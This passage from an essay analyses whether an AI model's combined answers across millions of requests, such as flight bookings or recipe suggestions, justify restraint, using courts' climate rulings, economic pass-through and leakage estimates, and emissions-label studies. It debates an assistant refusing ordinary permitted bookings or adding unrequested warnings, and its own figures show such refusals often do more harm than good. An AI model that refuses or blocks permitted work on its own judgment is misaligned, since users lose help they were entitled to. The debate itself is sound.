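The number cancels only if each request adds about the average harm. When it doesn't, thinking about the whole policy helps, but a thousand may be the wrong number to imagine. Suppose the chicken supplier's next cut is known to be 4,000 meals away. If 1,000 buyers drop out, nothing happens, just as if one had. If 10,000 drop out, the supplier cancels 10,000 meals, one for each buyer. Imagining a thousand senders works for estimating what proportion of them are malicious. But to tell whether a total crosses a trigger, one needs to know how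 many requests the model really receives, and a copy in one conversation normally can't find that out.

Refusal also works differently for the chemicals question than for flights. If Claude refused the question, 999 harmless people would lose something so that one dangerous person didn't get it. Better evidence about the sender would help. Anthropic says, for example, that Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who wants to kill his sister with it. With flights, every traveller gets the benefit and does the harm, so there is no guilty sender to identify, and more information about a traveller mostly shows how much the trip is worth to them. Anthropic also says that users who get help by giving a false story take on part of the responsibility for what follows, but travellers don't need to lie to book a flight.

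Anthropic mentions one problem that looks more like Glover's bandits and their beans. A user may split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent, and Anthropic says thinking about policies can help Claude deal with this. But those pieces come from one person with one purpose, while the flights come from strangers with no common plan. The passage on policies therefore supports the claim that a model's answers belong together, but it doesn't directly support the idea that many small harms across those answers add up to a reason for restraint.

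### The conversation, the model or the developer

The agent could be the copy of the model in a single conversation, because that copy makes the booking. It knows what this traveller has said, but it usually knows nothing about the other conversations, and it can't see how many seats the model has booked this week or change the weights. If agents are responsible only for what they know about and control, the copy is responsible for one booking at most, and the excuse that one choice makes no difference is about as good for the copy as for the user.

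Parfit claims that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. If so, each copy of a model would be like one of his Harmless Torturers, and the fact that its own act makes no difference might not excuse it. Nefsky's doubt about which acts belong to such a set is easy to answer for copies, since everything they do comes from the same weights. But sharing weights doesn't explain why any one of their acts is wrong.

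There would also be no reason to limit Parfit's set to one model. It would include the seats that people booked through rival assistants or on an airline's website, and the passengers' own decisions to fly. If belonging to that set makes the copy's booking wrong, it makes the user's flight wrong too. In that case the user never had the excuse, and the model's total effect is irrelevant.

The torturer of the Bad Old Days is a better comparison for step 4, because we can condemn him without a theory about sets of acts. He made every turn of his switch himself. Step 4 likewise requires someone responsible for all of a model's answers, and a single conversation produces only some of them.

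Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives another reason to look beyond the conversation. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values. Großmann argues that it doesn't generally carry over from the parts to the whole, so systems that each behave well can do harm together. A million polite and accurate flight bookings might be an example. But he also warns that a harmful outcome doesn't prove the system was at fault, since a well-behaved system can contribute to harm through effects outside it.

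The model is a better candidate, since one set of weights produces every answer. Anthropic comes close to treating Claude this way in a passage about illegitimate seizures of power, which have historically needed many people's cooperation. It wants Claude to think of itself as one, or "perhaps many", of the hands that such seizures require, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. A model whose copies did all the soldiers' work could not claim, as one soldier among thousands can, that its refusal would change nothing. The passage covers only seizures of power, however, and not ordinary purchases.

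The answers may not be the model's own acts, since it didn't choose its training, can't revise its own weights, and will probably be replaced by a newer version before long. Philosophers also disagree about whether a model can deserve blame. But blame may not be needed here. People can call a railway timetable bad without blaming it, and somebody deciding how an assistant should handle flights can judge its policy in the same way.

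Unlike the copy or the model, the developer chooses the training, can change all the answers together, and can see totals. Anthropic says Claude should follow its specific guidelines partly because the company can see patterns across many interactions that one conversation may not reveal. It also describes itself as the entity that "trains and is ultimately responsible for Claude".

But developers control their models imperfectly, and Anthropic admits that Claude may not always behave as intended. Other companies share the responsibility. A travel firm that builds a product on Claude must accept Anthropic's usage policies, and by accepting them it takes on responsibility for appropriate use on its platform. If the firm tells the assistant to offer flights first, that part of the assistant's policy is the firm's. When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can no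 longer change how the downloaded copies answer.

A recent European copyright case shows how a company might be held responsible for what its chatbot produces at a user's request. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, claims that Google's chatbot Gemini repeatedly copied its news articles. According to *AI And Copyright* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice, among other things, whether a chatbot's provider is copying an article when a user's prompt matches the article's text and the response displays that text.

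Advocate General Szpunar advised the court in a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, he would hold the provider responsible if the infringing use is part of its business model, or if the provider has failed to take suitable measures to prevent it. He also thinks a chatbot normally infringes the publisher's right to make its articles available when it repeatedly gives answers of this kind to related questions. So he attributes a pattern of answers to the provider, even though users typed the questions. The analogy is imperfect because Google's system does the copying itself, while an assistant that books a flight doesn't itself burn the jet fuel.

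The best reading of step 4 is that the agent is the developer, together with any business that adds its own instructions, and that the model carries out their policy. On this reading, the dispute about duplicates matters less, because both sides agree that changing the weights changes all the answers. The copy in the conversation still has to apply the policy to what this traveller has said. But the developer's policy takes effect only through the requests of millions of other people, who make their own decisions.

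### What the user decides

People used to book many flights by telephone. The phone companies carried a huge number of those calls, and nobody held them responsible for the flights. The callers decided where to go, and the companies only passed on what they said. A defender of the assistant can argue that it does the same, since users decide to fly and the assistant carries out their wishes.

This objection shows that a huge total effect is not enough to make a company responsible, even when one company with one set of rules produces it. But the phone company is innocent largely because it has no influence over what callers say to the airline. It can't suggest the train or put the cheapest flight at the top of a list. An assistant is less like a phone line when the user leaves more for it to decide.

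When a traveller says "Book me on the 8.10 to Nice on Friday", the assistant has almost nothing left to decide. It can refuse or comment, which a phone line can't, but the traveller has already chosen to fly. Anthropic says that harm that occurs through someone else's free choice is generally less bad than harm the model does directly. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, and considers the teacher less culpable, though perhaps not blameless. It also compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. No equivalent code forbids a short flight, so an assistant that just books the flight as asked is fairly close to a phone line carrying the traveller's decision.

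"Plan me a long weekend somewhere warm" leaves much more open. Suppose 1,000 people send this request. 300 will fly regardless of what the assistant proposes, 100 refuse to fly, and 600 will take whichever option it recommends. The assistant effectively decides how those 600 people travel. If the developer changes what the model recommends, all 600 trips change without any request being refused. The users can still read the plan and reject it, so they share responsibility for the trip, but the assistant is no longer comparable to a phone line.

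Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes language models as "copilots" that produce content on request and AI agents as "autopilots" that take actions towards a user's goal. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. The user hasn't settled which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for consent or whether it may delegate tasks to others, so the agent would have to work these out itself. Under the common law of agency, an agent acts on behalf of another person, called the principal, and under that person's control. A principal exercises less of that control when the request is more open.

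The user's expectations don't always settle what an assistant should do. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, define an assistant as a system that plans and carries out actions for a user in line with the user's expectations, but they argue that it must also respond to the competing claims of developers and society. When a traveller has no preference between the train and the plane, the assistant can decide by comparing the harm each would do to other people.

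An assistant can also act unprompted. Somebody asks it to find a free weekend in their calendar, and it suggests a flight to Rome as well. If it then books the flight, it is like the adviser in another of Anthropic's examples, who moves a client's money into bad investments without being told to. Anthropic thinks that adviser is more culpable than one who makes the same investments on the client's instructions. Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard for behaviour that nobody explicitly requested and that depends on Claude's own judgement.

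Part of the holiday plan is also uninstructed in this sense, because the user asked for a weekend away and nobody asked for a flight. A warning about emissions that the user didn't request is uninstructed too, so the higher standard also applies to some forms of restraint.

The model therefore has more control when a request is open than when it is stated, and more still when it acts unprompted. Step 4 is weakest for stated requests, where the developer is responsible for little more than a policy of not refusing. It is much stronger for open requests and unprompted suggestions, where the model's answers partly determine what people do.

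### Large actors who pleaded a small share

Courts have already dealt with actors much larger than one traveller but too small to cause or prevent climate change alone. Several of these actors argued that their share was too small to matter.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Environmental Protection Agency defended its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars partly by arguing that regulation would do little to protect the Massachusetts coast, especially with emissions rising in countries such as China and India. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency five to four. The majority noted that American transport produced more than 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. It reasoned that regulators rarely solve a huge problem in one step, and that a cut at home would slow the growth of global emissions whatever other countries did. This argument was about whether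 Massachusetts had the right to sue, so the judges did not decide how much anybody must cut.

In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the environmental group Urgenda, that required the Dutch State to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The State had pointed out that the Netherlands produces only a small fraction of the world's emissions. The court answered that each country is responsible for its own part, and that no reduction is negligible because every reduction leaves more of the world's remaining carbon budget. An appeal court had already rejected the State's claim that the emissions would move to other countries.

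In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, and rejected what it called the "drop in the ocean" argument. It was enough that reasonable measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, so the women did not have to show that the harm would have been avoided if Switzerland had done more. This resembles Nefsky's account of helping without making a difference.

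Dutch judges have since used that ruling against their own government. Mondaq's *Hague District Court Rules The State Of The Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute* reports that in January 2026 the court found the State had failed to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, from climate change, and ordered it to put absolute emission targets into law within 18 months. The State appealed, and Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026) reports that in November the appeal court kept most of the order in force during the appeal. The judges exempted aviation and shipping, mainly because Greenpeace, which brought the case, had made no request about them.

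Shell's case is closer to an AI assistant's, because most of the emissions in dispute come from customers burning the fuel it sells. In 2021 a district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including its customers', to 45 per cent below their 2019 level by 2030. The appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. According to TRT World's *Hague court reverses major ruling against Shell, a blow to climate justice*, the appeal court still acknowledged that Shell had a responsibility to cut emissions. Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak* reports that the court found too little scientific agreement on what percentage a single company should cut.

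The appeal judges had another objection to a target for customers' emissions. Shell sells a lot of fuel that other companies produce, and it could meet the target by selling less of that fuel. Other traders would then take over those sales, and the world's emissions wouldn't fall. But the judges did not apply this reasoning to everything Shell does. They said its planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its responsibility.

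Milieudefensie, the Dutch environmental group that brought the case, took it to the Supreme Court, which heard it in May 2026. *Big Oil on Trial* (Donovan, 2026), a post on a blog about Shell, described the case as still undecided in mid-October. According to Milieudefensie's account in *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak* (Duurzaam Ondernemen), Shell argues both that a duty to cut would endanger the energy supply and that it would have no effect because other companies would sell the oil and gas instead. These claims conflict, because if other companies replaced every barrel, there would be no shortage. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it said that restraint is pointless because travellers will book elsewhere, and also that restraint would prevent those travellers from taking their trips.

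A French court has been less receptive to arguments like Shell's. Sarliève (2026), in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*, reports a Paris ruling of 25 June that TotalEnergies must account for emissions from customers who burn its oil and gas. Milieudefensie says the court rejected the company's claims that it had no influence over those emissions and that a duty to act would be ineffective.

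These rulings fit Glover's distinction between "one person changes nothing" and "if I don't do it, someone else will". Judges repeatedly rejected a small share as an excuse for a state or a large company. They disagreed about the excuse that someone else will do it, which a court in The Hague accepted as a reason against an order on Shell's sales but a court in Paris rejected. The judges were applying statutes, human rights law and duties of care that don't cover holiday bookings, so their decisions are at most a guide to how the moral argument might go.

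A state is not much like an assistant, because it governs the people who cause the emissions, can tax or ban what they do, and has a legal duty to protect its inhabitants. A developer has no such authority over travellers. An oil company is a closer match, because its customers choose to burn the fuel just as an assistant's users choose to fly. But Shell also extracts oil, whereas an assistant produces neither fuel nor airline seats. An assistant that books a flight the user asked for is more like Shell reselling other companies' fuel, and the appeal judges thought that cutting those resales would achieve nothing.

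The comparison changes when the assistant suggests a flight that the user hadn't thought of. Milieudefensie accuses Shell of creating the demand it claims only to serve, and a developer whose model suggests flights could face the same accusation. For flights that users were going to take anyway, the appeal judges' reasoning applies only to the extent that users would otherwise book them elsewhere.

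## Estimate what the model can change

How many travellers would book elsewhere is a question of fact. So is the rest of step 3, the claim that a model's answers to all requests of a kind make a difference together. Testing that claim for a particular kind of request takes six numbers:

net effect = requests of the kind × share open to influence × share of users who comply × (1 − leakage) × pass-through × harm per unit

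Because the numbers multiply, a single very small one makes the net effect small, however many requests the model handles.

### The numbers a developer can measure

The relevant requests are all those a policy covers, such as every short-flight booking an assistant handles in a year. The developer, or the travel firm that uses its model, can count them from its records. Open requests are harder to count because "plan me a weekend away" counts only if it leads to a flight booking.

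The share open to influence is the proportion of requests where the user could realistically do something else. An assistant that steers people towards trains can do very little about a flight from Dublin to Málaga. The developer can estimate the share by checking 2,000 randomly chosen bookings against a rail timetable. If 10 per cent have a good rail alternative, the share for all bookings is very likely between 8.7 and 11.3 per cent.

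The share of users who comply is the proportion of those users who make the choice the policy is meant to produce, at least in that conversation. For a refusal it is 100 per cent, because the assistant doesn't make the booking. For a suggestion, the developer has to run a trial. The assistant could suggest the train to a random half of the users and not mention trains to the other half, and the developer could then compare how many in each half book a flight. Without the second group, the developer would also count people who were going to take the train anyway.

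Leakage covers what users do after the conversation. If someone agrees to take the train and then buys a plane ticket on the airline's website, they have complied, but the trip counts as leakage. Ignoring the suggestion and booking the flight through the assistant is non-compliance instead. Leakage is the hardest number for a developer to measure because it happens outside the assistant.

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that the effect of using a chatbot always depends on what people would otherwise have done. He describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to the language model GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as the stranger did, and the other two activities didn't reduce it. The chatbot therefore seems to help people who would otherwise have watched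 videos and to make no difference for people who would have talked to the stranger. Likewise, booking a flight through an assistant adds a passenger if the user would otherwise have stayed at home, but not if the user would have bought the same seat on the airline's website.

Tappin suggests studying what chatbots replace with methods from social media research, such as diaries, repeated surveys, tracking of online behaviour and experiments in which people give up a service for a while. These methods all have gaps. Online tracking would miss a phone call to a travel agent, and people's reports of their own behaviour can be unreliable. The alternatives also change as more people use AI. Tappin imagines somebody whose friend is too busy with a chatbot to talk. A traveller turned away by one assistant may also ask another.

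### Why production falls by less than purchases

When people stop buying something, sellers lower the price a little to find other buyers, so production usually falls by less than the number of forgone purchases. Pass-through is the fall in production as a share of those forgone purchases.

It depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price rises by 1 per cent. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers change their purchases in response to the same rise. It is negative because people buy less, so the formula drops the minus sign.

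Call the supply elasticity S and the absolute value of the demand elasticity E. Suppose restraint removes D per cent of purchases and the price then falls by p per cent. Sellers offer S × p per cent less, and other buyers buy E × p per cent more. The market balances again when those two changes add up to the original loss:

D = (S × p) + (E × p), so p = D / (S + E)

Production falls by S × p, which equals D × S / (S + E). Dividing by D gives

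pass-through = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + absolute value of demand elasticity)

If output is fixed, as for ranchers who always fill their grazing permits, the supply elasticity is zero. Pass-through is also zero because the price falls until other people buy everything. If sellers can expand or shrink at a constant cost, pass-through is close to 100 per cent. Pass-through also depends on the period. It is close to zero for tomorrow's flight because the plane flies anyway, but over several years an airline can cut a route or order fewer aircraft. Buffers can delay this response.

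Economists estimate elasticities from how sales and output responded to earlier changes in prices, costs or taxes. A developer can't estimate pass-through from its own trial. A trial on 1 per cent of its users can show whether those users fly less, but it is much too small to change fares, so it can't show how other travellers and the airlines would respond. The formula also assumes that many sellers compete. An airline with a route to itself might leave its fares unchanged or cancel the route.

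The last factor, harm per unit, converts production into something like tonnes of carbon dioxide or numbers of animals. It should subtract the harm done by whatever people do instead. Skyscanner's *Our Journey Towards Sustainability* puts average train emissions 80 per cent below a flight's over the same distance. Replacing a flight that emits 0.1 tonnes with a train journey would then save 0.08 tonnes.

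### Refusing flights that have a rail alternative

Suppose, using invented figures, that people take a billion short flights a year and one assistant books 50 million of them, or 5 per cent. Its developer has it refuse the 5 million bookings for which there is a good train. Of the users it turns away, 80 per cent book the flight elsewhere. The supply elasticity is 1.5 and the demand elasticity has an absolute value of 1.0, so pass-through is 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.6.

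| Factor | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Requests of the kind | 50 million | 50 million trips |
| Share open to influence | 10% | 5 million trips |
| Share of users who comply | 100% (refusal) | 5 million trips |
| 1 − leakage | 20% | 1 million trips forgone |
| Pass-through | 0.6 | 600,000 fewer trips flown |
| Harm per unit | 0.1 tonnes | 60,000 tonnes |

The million forgone trips are 0.1 per cent of the market. Fares fall by 0.1 / 2.5, or 0.04 per cent, which is four cents on a €100 ticket. The lower fares lead other people to take 400,000 more trips, so the total falls by 600,000, or 0.06 per cent of the market. The assistant's footprint is more than 80 times as large as this reduction.

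Step 3 is still true in this example. By Bressler's estimate, 60,000 tonnes of emissions cause about 14 deaths. But the developer has to refuse 5 million people to prevent those emissions, so the block effect per request is only 12 kg, about an eighth of the emissions from one seat.

A traveller who decides for herself not to fly cuts emissions by five times as much as the assistant does by refusing to book her flight. If her expected effect is about average, she removes 0.6 of a trip, or 60 kg. Refusing her saves only 12 kg, because four out of five people in her position fly anyway. If the assistant handled ten times as many bookings and nothing else changed, it would save ten times as many tonnes, but still only 12 kg for each user refused. So although the model's total effect is not zero, the model has a better excuse for booking any one seat than the user has for asking for it.

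If all one million people who gave up the flight took the train instead, each adding the average 0.02 tonnes of emissions, the saving would fall to 40,000 tonnes, or 8 kg for each user the model refused. An extra passenger on a train that was already running adds less than the average, so the true figure would probably be between 8 and 12 kg.

The result is most sensitive to leakage, as the following table shows.

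| Leakage | Fewer trips flown | Tonnes saved | Saving per user refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500,000 | 150,000 | 30 kg |
| 80% | 600,000 | 60,000 | 12 kg |
| 95% | 150,000 | 15,000 | 3 kg |
| 99% | 30,000 | 3,000 | 0.6 kg |

A developer that estimates leakage at 80 per cent when it is 95 per cent will overestimate the saving fourfold. A 15 per cent error in emissions per seat would change the estimate by only 15 per cent. Leakage could easily be above 90 per cent when users can easily switch to a rival, so a developer with a limited research budget should spend most of it on estimating leakage.

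### The estimate of nine million animals

One published estimate holds that ChatGPT could spare more than 9 million animals a year by suggesting plant-based meals by default. It rests on these assumptions:

1. ChatGPT has 500 million users, and 1 per cent of them ask about recipes each day, which makes 5 million meals.
2. Half of those requests are open enough for a plant-based suggestion, which leaves 2.5 million meals.
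3. The suggestion moves 30 per cent of those meals away from animal products, which is 750,000 meals a day or about 274 million a year.
4. Every 30 such meals spare one animal, which gives 9.1 million animals.

The calculation includes every factor of the net effect except leakage and pass-through. It therefore assumes that people who eat lentils don't eat extra chicken later, and that farmers raise fewer animals in exact proportion to the meat that users don't buy. It also assumes that the suggestion works equally well throughout the year.

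Pass-through for meat varies by species and country. Using the 0.6 from the flight example as an illustration reduces the estimate from 9.1 million animals to 5.5 million.

Persistence is the share of the initial effect that remains over time. Users who don't want a plant-based dinner will learn to type "with chicken" or change a setting. If the effect halves every three months, its average over the first year is about a third of what it was on the first day. The estimate then falls to about 1.9 million animals, or one for roughly every 500 open recipe requests, compared with one for every 100 in the original estimate. If the suggestion initially changes 10 per cent of meals instead of 30, the estimate falls further, to about 600,000 animals.

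Other corrections raise the estimate. A recipe often feeds a family, and at 2.5 people per recipe the 600,000 becomes 1.5 million. A user who learns to cook a good lentil curry may also make it again without asking. The figure of 30 meals per animal could be too high or too low, because a cow provides hundreds of meals, a chicken provides only a few, and a single plate of prawns contains several animals. A default that mostly replaced beef would therefore spare far fewer animals than one that mostly replaced prawns.

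The calculation shows that the total could plausibly be large, but it is too rough to give a figure as exact as nine million. The 30 per cent has the least support, because it is a guess about how people would respond.

### What emissions labels did to flight bookings

Several flight-booking sites now show customers each flight's estimated emissions next to the fare. This is a mild form of influence, and researchers have measured whether it changes what people choose.

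The largest effects come from experiments with imaginary trips. The UK Department for Transport's *Exploring the effect of carbon labels on consumer flight choices* (2024) describes a trial in which 6,176 people each made eight choices on a simulated booking site in November 2023. They chose the lower-carbon flight 32 per cent of the time without emissions information, 46 per cent with emissions in kilograms, and between 51 and 56 per cent with graphic labels. But nobody paid for a ticket, and participants could tell which choice would look virtuous. The effect also shrank as the greener flight became more expensive. Between 13 and 15 per cent of the people who saw labels said the labels made them feel they could take more flights a year, which would reduce the saving.

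Shier, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *Effects of Emissions Labels on Consumer Choice of Lower-Emission Flights*, hid the purpose of their experiment by telling 1,000 adults in Ireland that it was about online shopping and having them use a pretend clothes shop first. Participants then booked holidays in Málaga, New York and Santorini, including hotels and activities, on a site that looked like Google Flights. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no emissions information, each flight's emissions in kilograms, the kilograms with a comparison to the route's typical flight, or the kilograms and comparison plus the number of trees needed to absorb the difference.

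Showing people the kilograms alone had no effect. Showing the comparison raised the probability of choosing the lowest-emission flight from 22 to 26 per cent, and showing the trees raised it to 28 per cent. Across the three holidays, people who saw the trees chose flights that emitted 47 kg less than the control group's, a cut of 3 per cent. Choosing the lowest-emission flight every time would have saved 213 kg.

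In a second task, Shier and colleagues told participants to book a customer the trip with the lowest emissions, to Lisbon, Istanbul or Tokyo. Of those who saw emissions in kilograms, 43 per cent found the best pair of flights, compared with 0.3 per cent of those who saw no emissions. So people can use the number when they want to, but most don't want to when booking their own holiday. The comparison labels misled some people. About 38 per cent of the participants who saw them chose Tokyo, twice the share in the group with no information, apparently because a long flight with a large percentage "saving" looked green.

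Evidence from real bookings suggests a modest effect. Shier and colleagues describe a study of Skyscanner data from 2019, in which labels increased bookings of lower-emission flights only when those flights were no worse in other ways. *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reports on a larger study of US domestic bookings from 2018 to 2022. Seven booking sites began showing emissions at different times, and travellers in some states use those sites more than travellers in others. If the information affected travellers' choices, lower-emission flights should have gained most where and when more people saw it.

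Lower-emission flights did gain bookings. *Impact of Flight Emissions Information on Consumer Demand* (2026) measures the change as an emissions elasticity, the percentage by which bookings of a flight fall when its emissions are 1 per cent higher. The elasticity rose from 0.23 to 0.28, or about 22 per cent, so a flight with emissions 10 per cent below its rival's would gain roughly another half a per cent in bookings. This is equivalent to travellers being willing to pay $33 more per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. The pandemic fell in the middle of the study period and changed who flew and why, and comparing states only partly corrects for this.

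People say they would pay more in surveys. Sanguinetti and Amenta (2021), in *Nudging consumers toward greener air travel by adding carbon to the equation*, asked over 450 employees of the University of California, Davis, to choose flights for imaginary work trips, and found they were willing to pay around $200 a ton. The $33 is an increase over an existing sensitivity and the $200 is a total, so the two don't measure quite the same thing. The employees were also imagining spending the university's money, not their own.

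The number of people who see or choose a labelled flight is a footprint, which doesn't measure how many choices the label changed. Skyscanner counts 361 million travellers since 2019 who have selected a flight with lower emissions than is typical for the route. Many would have done so anyway, as 32 per cent of the British control group did without seeing emissions figures. *Turning the Sky Green* (Mao, 2025) cites another footprint, a separate research team's estimate that Google's labels may have affected around 35 billion flight selections.

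None of these experiments offered people the train or a weekend at home, so they measure which flight people choose, not whether they fly. In the Irish experiment, the trees label cut emissions on the Málaga trip, the shortest of the three, by about 2.4 per cent. An assistant that achieved the same across 50 million short flights would save 120,000 tonnes on paper, twice what the refusals saved. But switching flights affects the pass-through, because both planes on a route usually still fly when a passenger moves from one to the other. *Resources* points out that greater demand for lower-emission flights doesn't by itself reduce emissions in the short run. The saving depends on whether airlines eventually change their aircraft and routes in response.

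An assistant can do more than label a flight. It may offer only one option and leave the user to ask for others, so the label studies are weak evidence about defaults. They do suggest that an estimate that assumes a 30 per cent response needs support from a trial.

### How much demand passes through assistants

Public figures on the first factor, the number of requests, come mostly from companies that sell to online shops. According to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), visits to US retail sites from AI sources were 91 per cent higher on Cyber Monday, 30 November, than a year earlier. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) gives the previous year's growth as 670 per cent. AI traffic was therefore almost 15 times its 2024 level.

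Fifteen times a very small number may still be small, and Adobe doesn't publish AI's share of visits or revenue. It reports that paid search brought in 31.5 per cent of Cyber Monday revenue, affiliates and partners 25.1 per cent and social media 4.5 per cent. If those categories don't overlap with AI referrals, at most 38.9 per cent is left for AI, email, ordinary search and people who go straight to the shop. That limit is too loose to be much use in estimating AI's share.

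Companies also disagree about whether visitors from AI services are more likely to buy. Adobe found that they were 72 per cent more likely than other visitors to complete a purchase. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026), an article in the German retail press, contrasts this with data from the analytics firm Quantum Metric, which found that 3.01 per cent of AI visits ended in a purchase, against 3.82 per cent of all visits. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, counted 6.6 times as many orders through AI channels as in 2025. Automated shopping agents, which could buy without a person present, still place far fewer orders than people do.

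Even an agreed conversion rate wouldn't be enough to work out the net effect of chatbots on purchases. Someone who clicks through from a chatbot may already have decided to buy a particular pair of boots and only wanted to know who had them in stock. Adobe counts clicks on links, so it also misses people who take a chatbot's advice and then go to the shop's site themselves.

The broadest figure comes from etailment's *US-Weihnachtsgeschäft* (2026), which reports that the software company Salesforce forecast that AI tools, including agents, would influence $75.8 billion (21 per cent) of the $357 billion that people spend online worldwide in the week of Cyber Monday. A purchase can count as influenced even if it would have happened anyway. Several companies' AI tools share the total, so the footprint of any one model is smaller. These figures cover shops, not airlines, so the 5 per cent of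 short flights in the worked example remains an assumption.

### When others take over what the model gives up

The excuse that a contribution is too small to matter doesn't work for a model that books 50 million flights. Glover described another excuse, that somebody else will do it if the model doesn't, and this one applies equally to a model with a billion users and one with a hundred.

*Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023) examines this second excuse. Venkatesh calls an act pre-empted if, whenever one person doesn't do it, someone else will do something similar with equivalent consequences. His example is the philosopher Bernard Williams's version of the chemical weapons scientist, a chemist called George who thinks nobody should develop such weapons. George's choice isn't tiny, but it makes no difference because someone else would do the work if he refused.

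The expected-effect reply doesn't help here, because someone will certainly do George's job whatever he chooses. Leakage, the share of a reduction that others offset, measures the same problem. At 100 per cent leakage, an assistant that refuses to help with any short flight has a net effect of zero.

Emissions caps can produce the same result even without a rival. Under cap-and-trade, a government limits total emissions and firms buy allowances to emit. If an assistant persuades people not to fly, airlines buy fewer allowances, and a power station or cement works can buy the freed allowances and emit the same amount. If the cap covered every flight in the worked example and other firms used all the freed allowances, the saving of 60,000 tonnes would fall to zero. If they used 70 per cent, 18,000 tonnes would remain, or 3.6 kg per user refused. An estimate should therefore multiply the carbon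 savings by the share of freed allowances that nobody reuses.

That share is often above zero. The EU's carbon market covers flights within Europe, but the EU also takes some surplus allowances out of circulation and can cancel them. A cap on carbon dioxide doesn't cover contrails, the streaks of cloud behind aircraft that also warm the planet, and a cement plant that buys an airline's allowances produces none. Venkatesh himself notes that some environmentalists buy allowances to retire them, and that many emissions don't need a permit at all.

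Venkatesh describes another way pre-emption could affect carbon. If people will eventually burn all the fossil fuel they can reach, someone else will burn whatever one person leaves. He thinks this is also unlikely to hold completely, since some fuel may stay in the ground, and slower emissions may do less harm even if the total is the same. So he expects pre-emption to reduce the effect of saving a tonne without cancelling it. Broome valued the expected harm of one drive in an SUV at about $1, and on Venkatesh's account the figure should be lower.

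Partial pre-emption gives the model only a partial excuse. In the flight example, the developer can say only that refusing bookings would save 12 kg per traveller instead of the 100 kg a naive estimate gives. George's excuse also depends on his replacement being no better or worse than he is. Venkatesh mentions that other chemists might pursue more dangerous research than George would. Similarly, a rival assistant might sell a refused traveller a longer flight or never mention trains, so refusing could do more harm than booking.

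Venkatesh answers the excuse by looking beyond the single actor. He draws on Iris Marion Young's account of the clothing industry, in which a factory that treated its workers better would lose its orders to a harsher competitor. No firm would change anything by acting alone, and the workers suffer because every firm is in that position. Young's solution is collective and political, and Venkatesh suspects that consequentialists need something like it too. In AI, this would mean developers acting together or supporting a rule that binds them all.

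Developers acting together may achieve less than expected. Suppose that, of the 4 million travellers who booked elsewhere, half used other assistants and half used airline websites. If the other assistants also refused, and four in five of the travellers they turned away booked on an airline website, the number of forgone trips would rise from 1 million to only 1.4 million. The same reasoning led the Dutch appeal judges to doubt that an order against Shell's resales would cut emissions. A fuel tax would reach every traveller however they booked, but only a government could impose it.

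Another reply doesn't depend on consequences. Williams used the case of George to argue that it matters to a person what he himself does, even when the outcome would be the same. Someone might likewise say that a developer should refuse to book harmful flights even if others would book them instead. But that reason is about taking part, so a developer with only ten users would have it too, and the model's total effect adds nothing to it.

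## Compare the total harm with the total benefit

A policy of restraint that prevents some harm also takes something useful away from users. People benefit from ordering meals, booking flights and asking questions, and an assistant that handles a million requests provides those benefits a million times. Anyone who adds up the harm across all those requests has to add up the benefit too.

### Scale multiplies both sides

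The number of requests cancelled out for the 1,000 travellers who each wanted a short flight, and the same happens with a million. Let b be the benefit of each request and h the harm, in the same unit. If b is 5 and h is 2, a critic can truthfully say that the assistant does 2 million units of harm, but stopping it would deprive its users of 5 million units of benefit. If b is 2 and h is 5, the request is a bad idea even when only one person makes it.

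A large total does raise the stakes, because a developer that misjudges whether b or h is larger repeats the mistake a million times. It should therefore check more carefully than one user would. Scale can also justify spending money to make h smaller. Paying €100,000 to cut the harm by 20 cents per request makes no sense for one request, but over a million requests it prevents €200,000 of harm. So a large total can be a good reason to make an activity less harmful without being a reason to discourage it.

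Leakage reduces both the harm a refusal prevents and the benefit it takes away, but not equally. A user who goes to a rival after a refusal does the same harm as before and gets the same benefit, minus the hassle of asking twice. Suppose the benefit b is 30, the harm h is 40 and the hassle takes 5 off the benefit. Without leakage, each refusal prevents 40 units of harm and the user loses 30 units of benefit, so refusing looks right. If 80 per cent of users go elsewhere, the average refusal prevents only 8 units of harm, while the average user loses 10 units of benefit, because a fifth of users lose 30 and the rest lose 5. With these numbers, once leakage passes two-thirds, refusing does more harm than good, even though the request does too.

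Some people refuse to make this kind of comparison. In *Against Vibes Part 2*, which asks whether using generative AI is wrong, Bowman rejects the idea that enough pleasure can justify a harm. He holds that a harmful action is unethical, however small the harm, if a harmless alternative exists. But the model's scale doesn't matter under this rule either, because a single harmful request is already forbidden, and a million similar requests can't make it more so.

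### The electricity that AI uses

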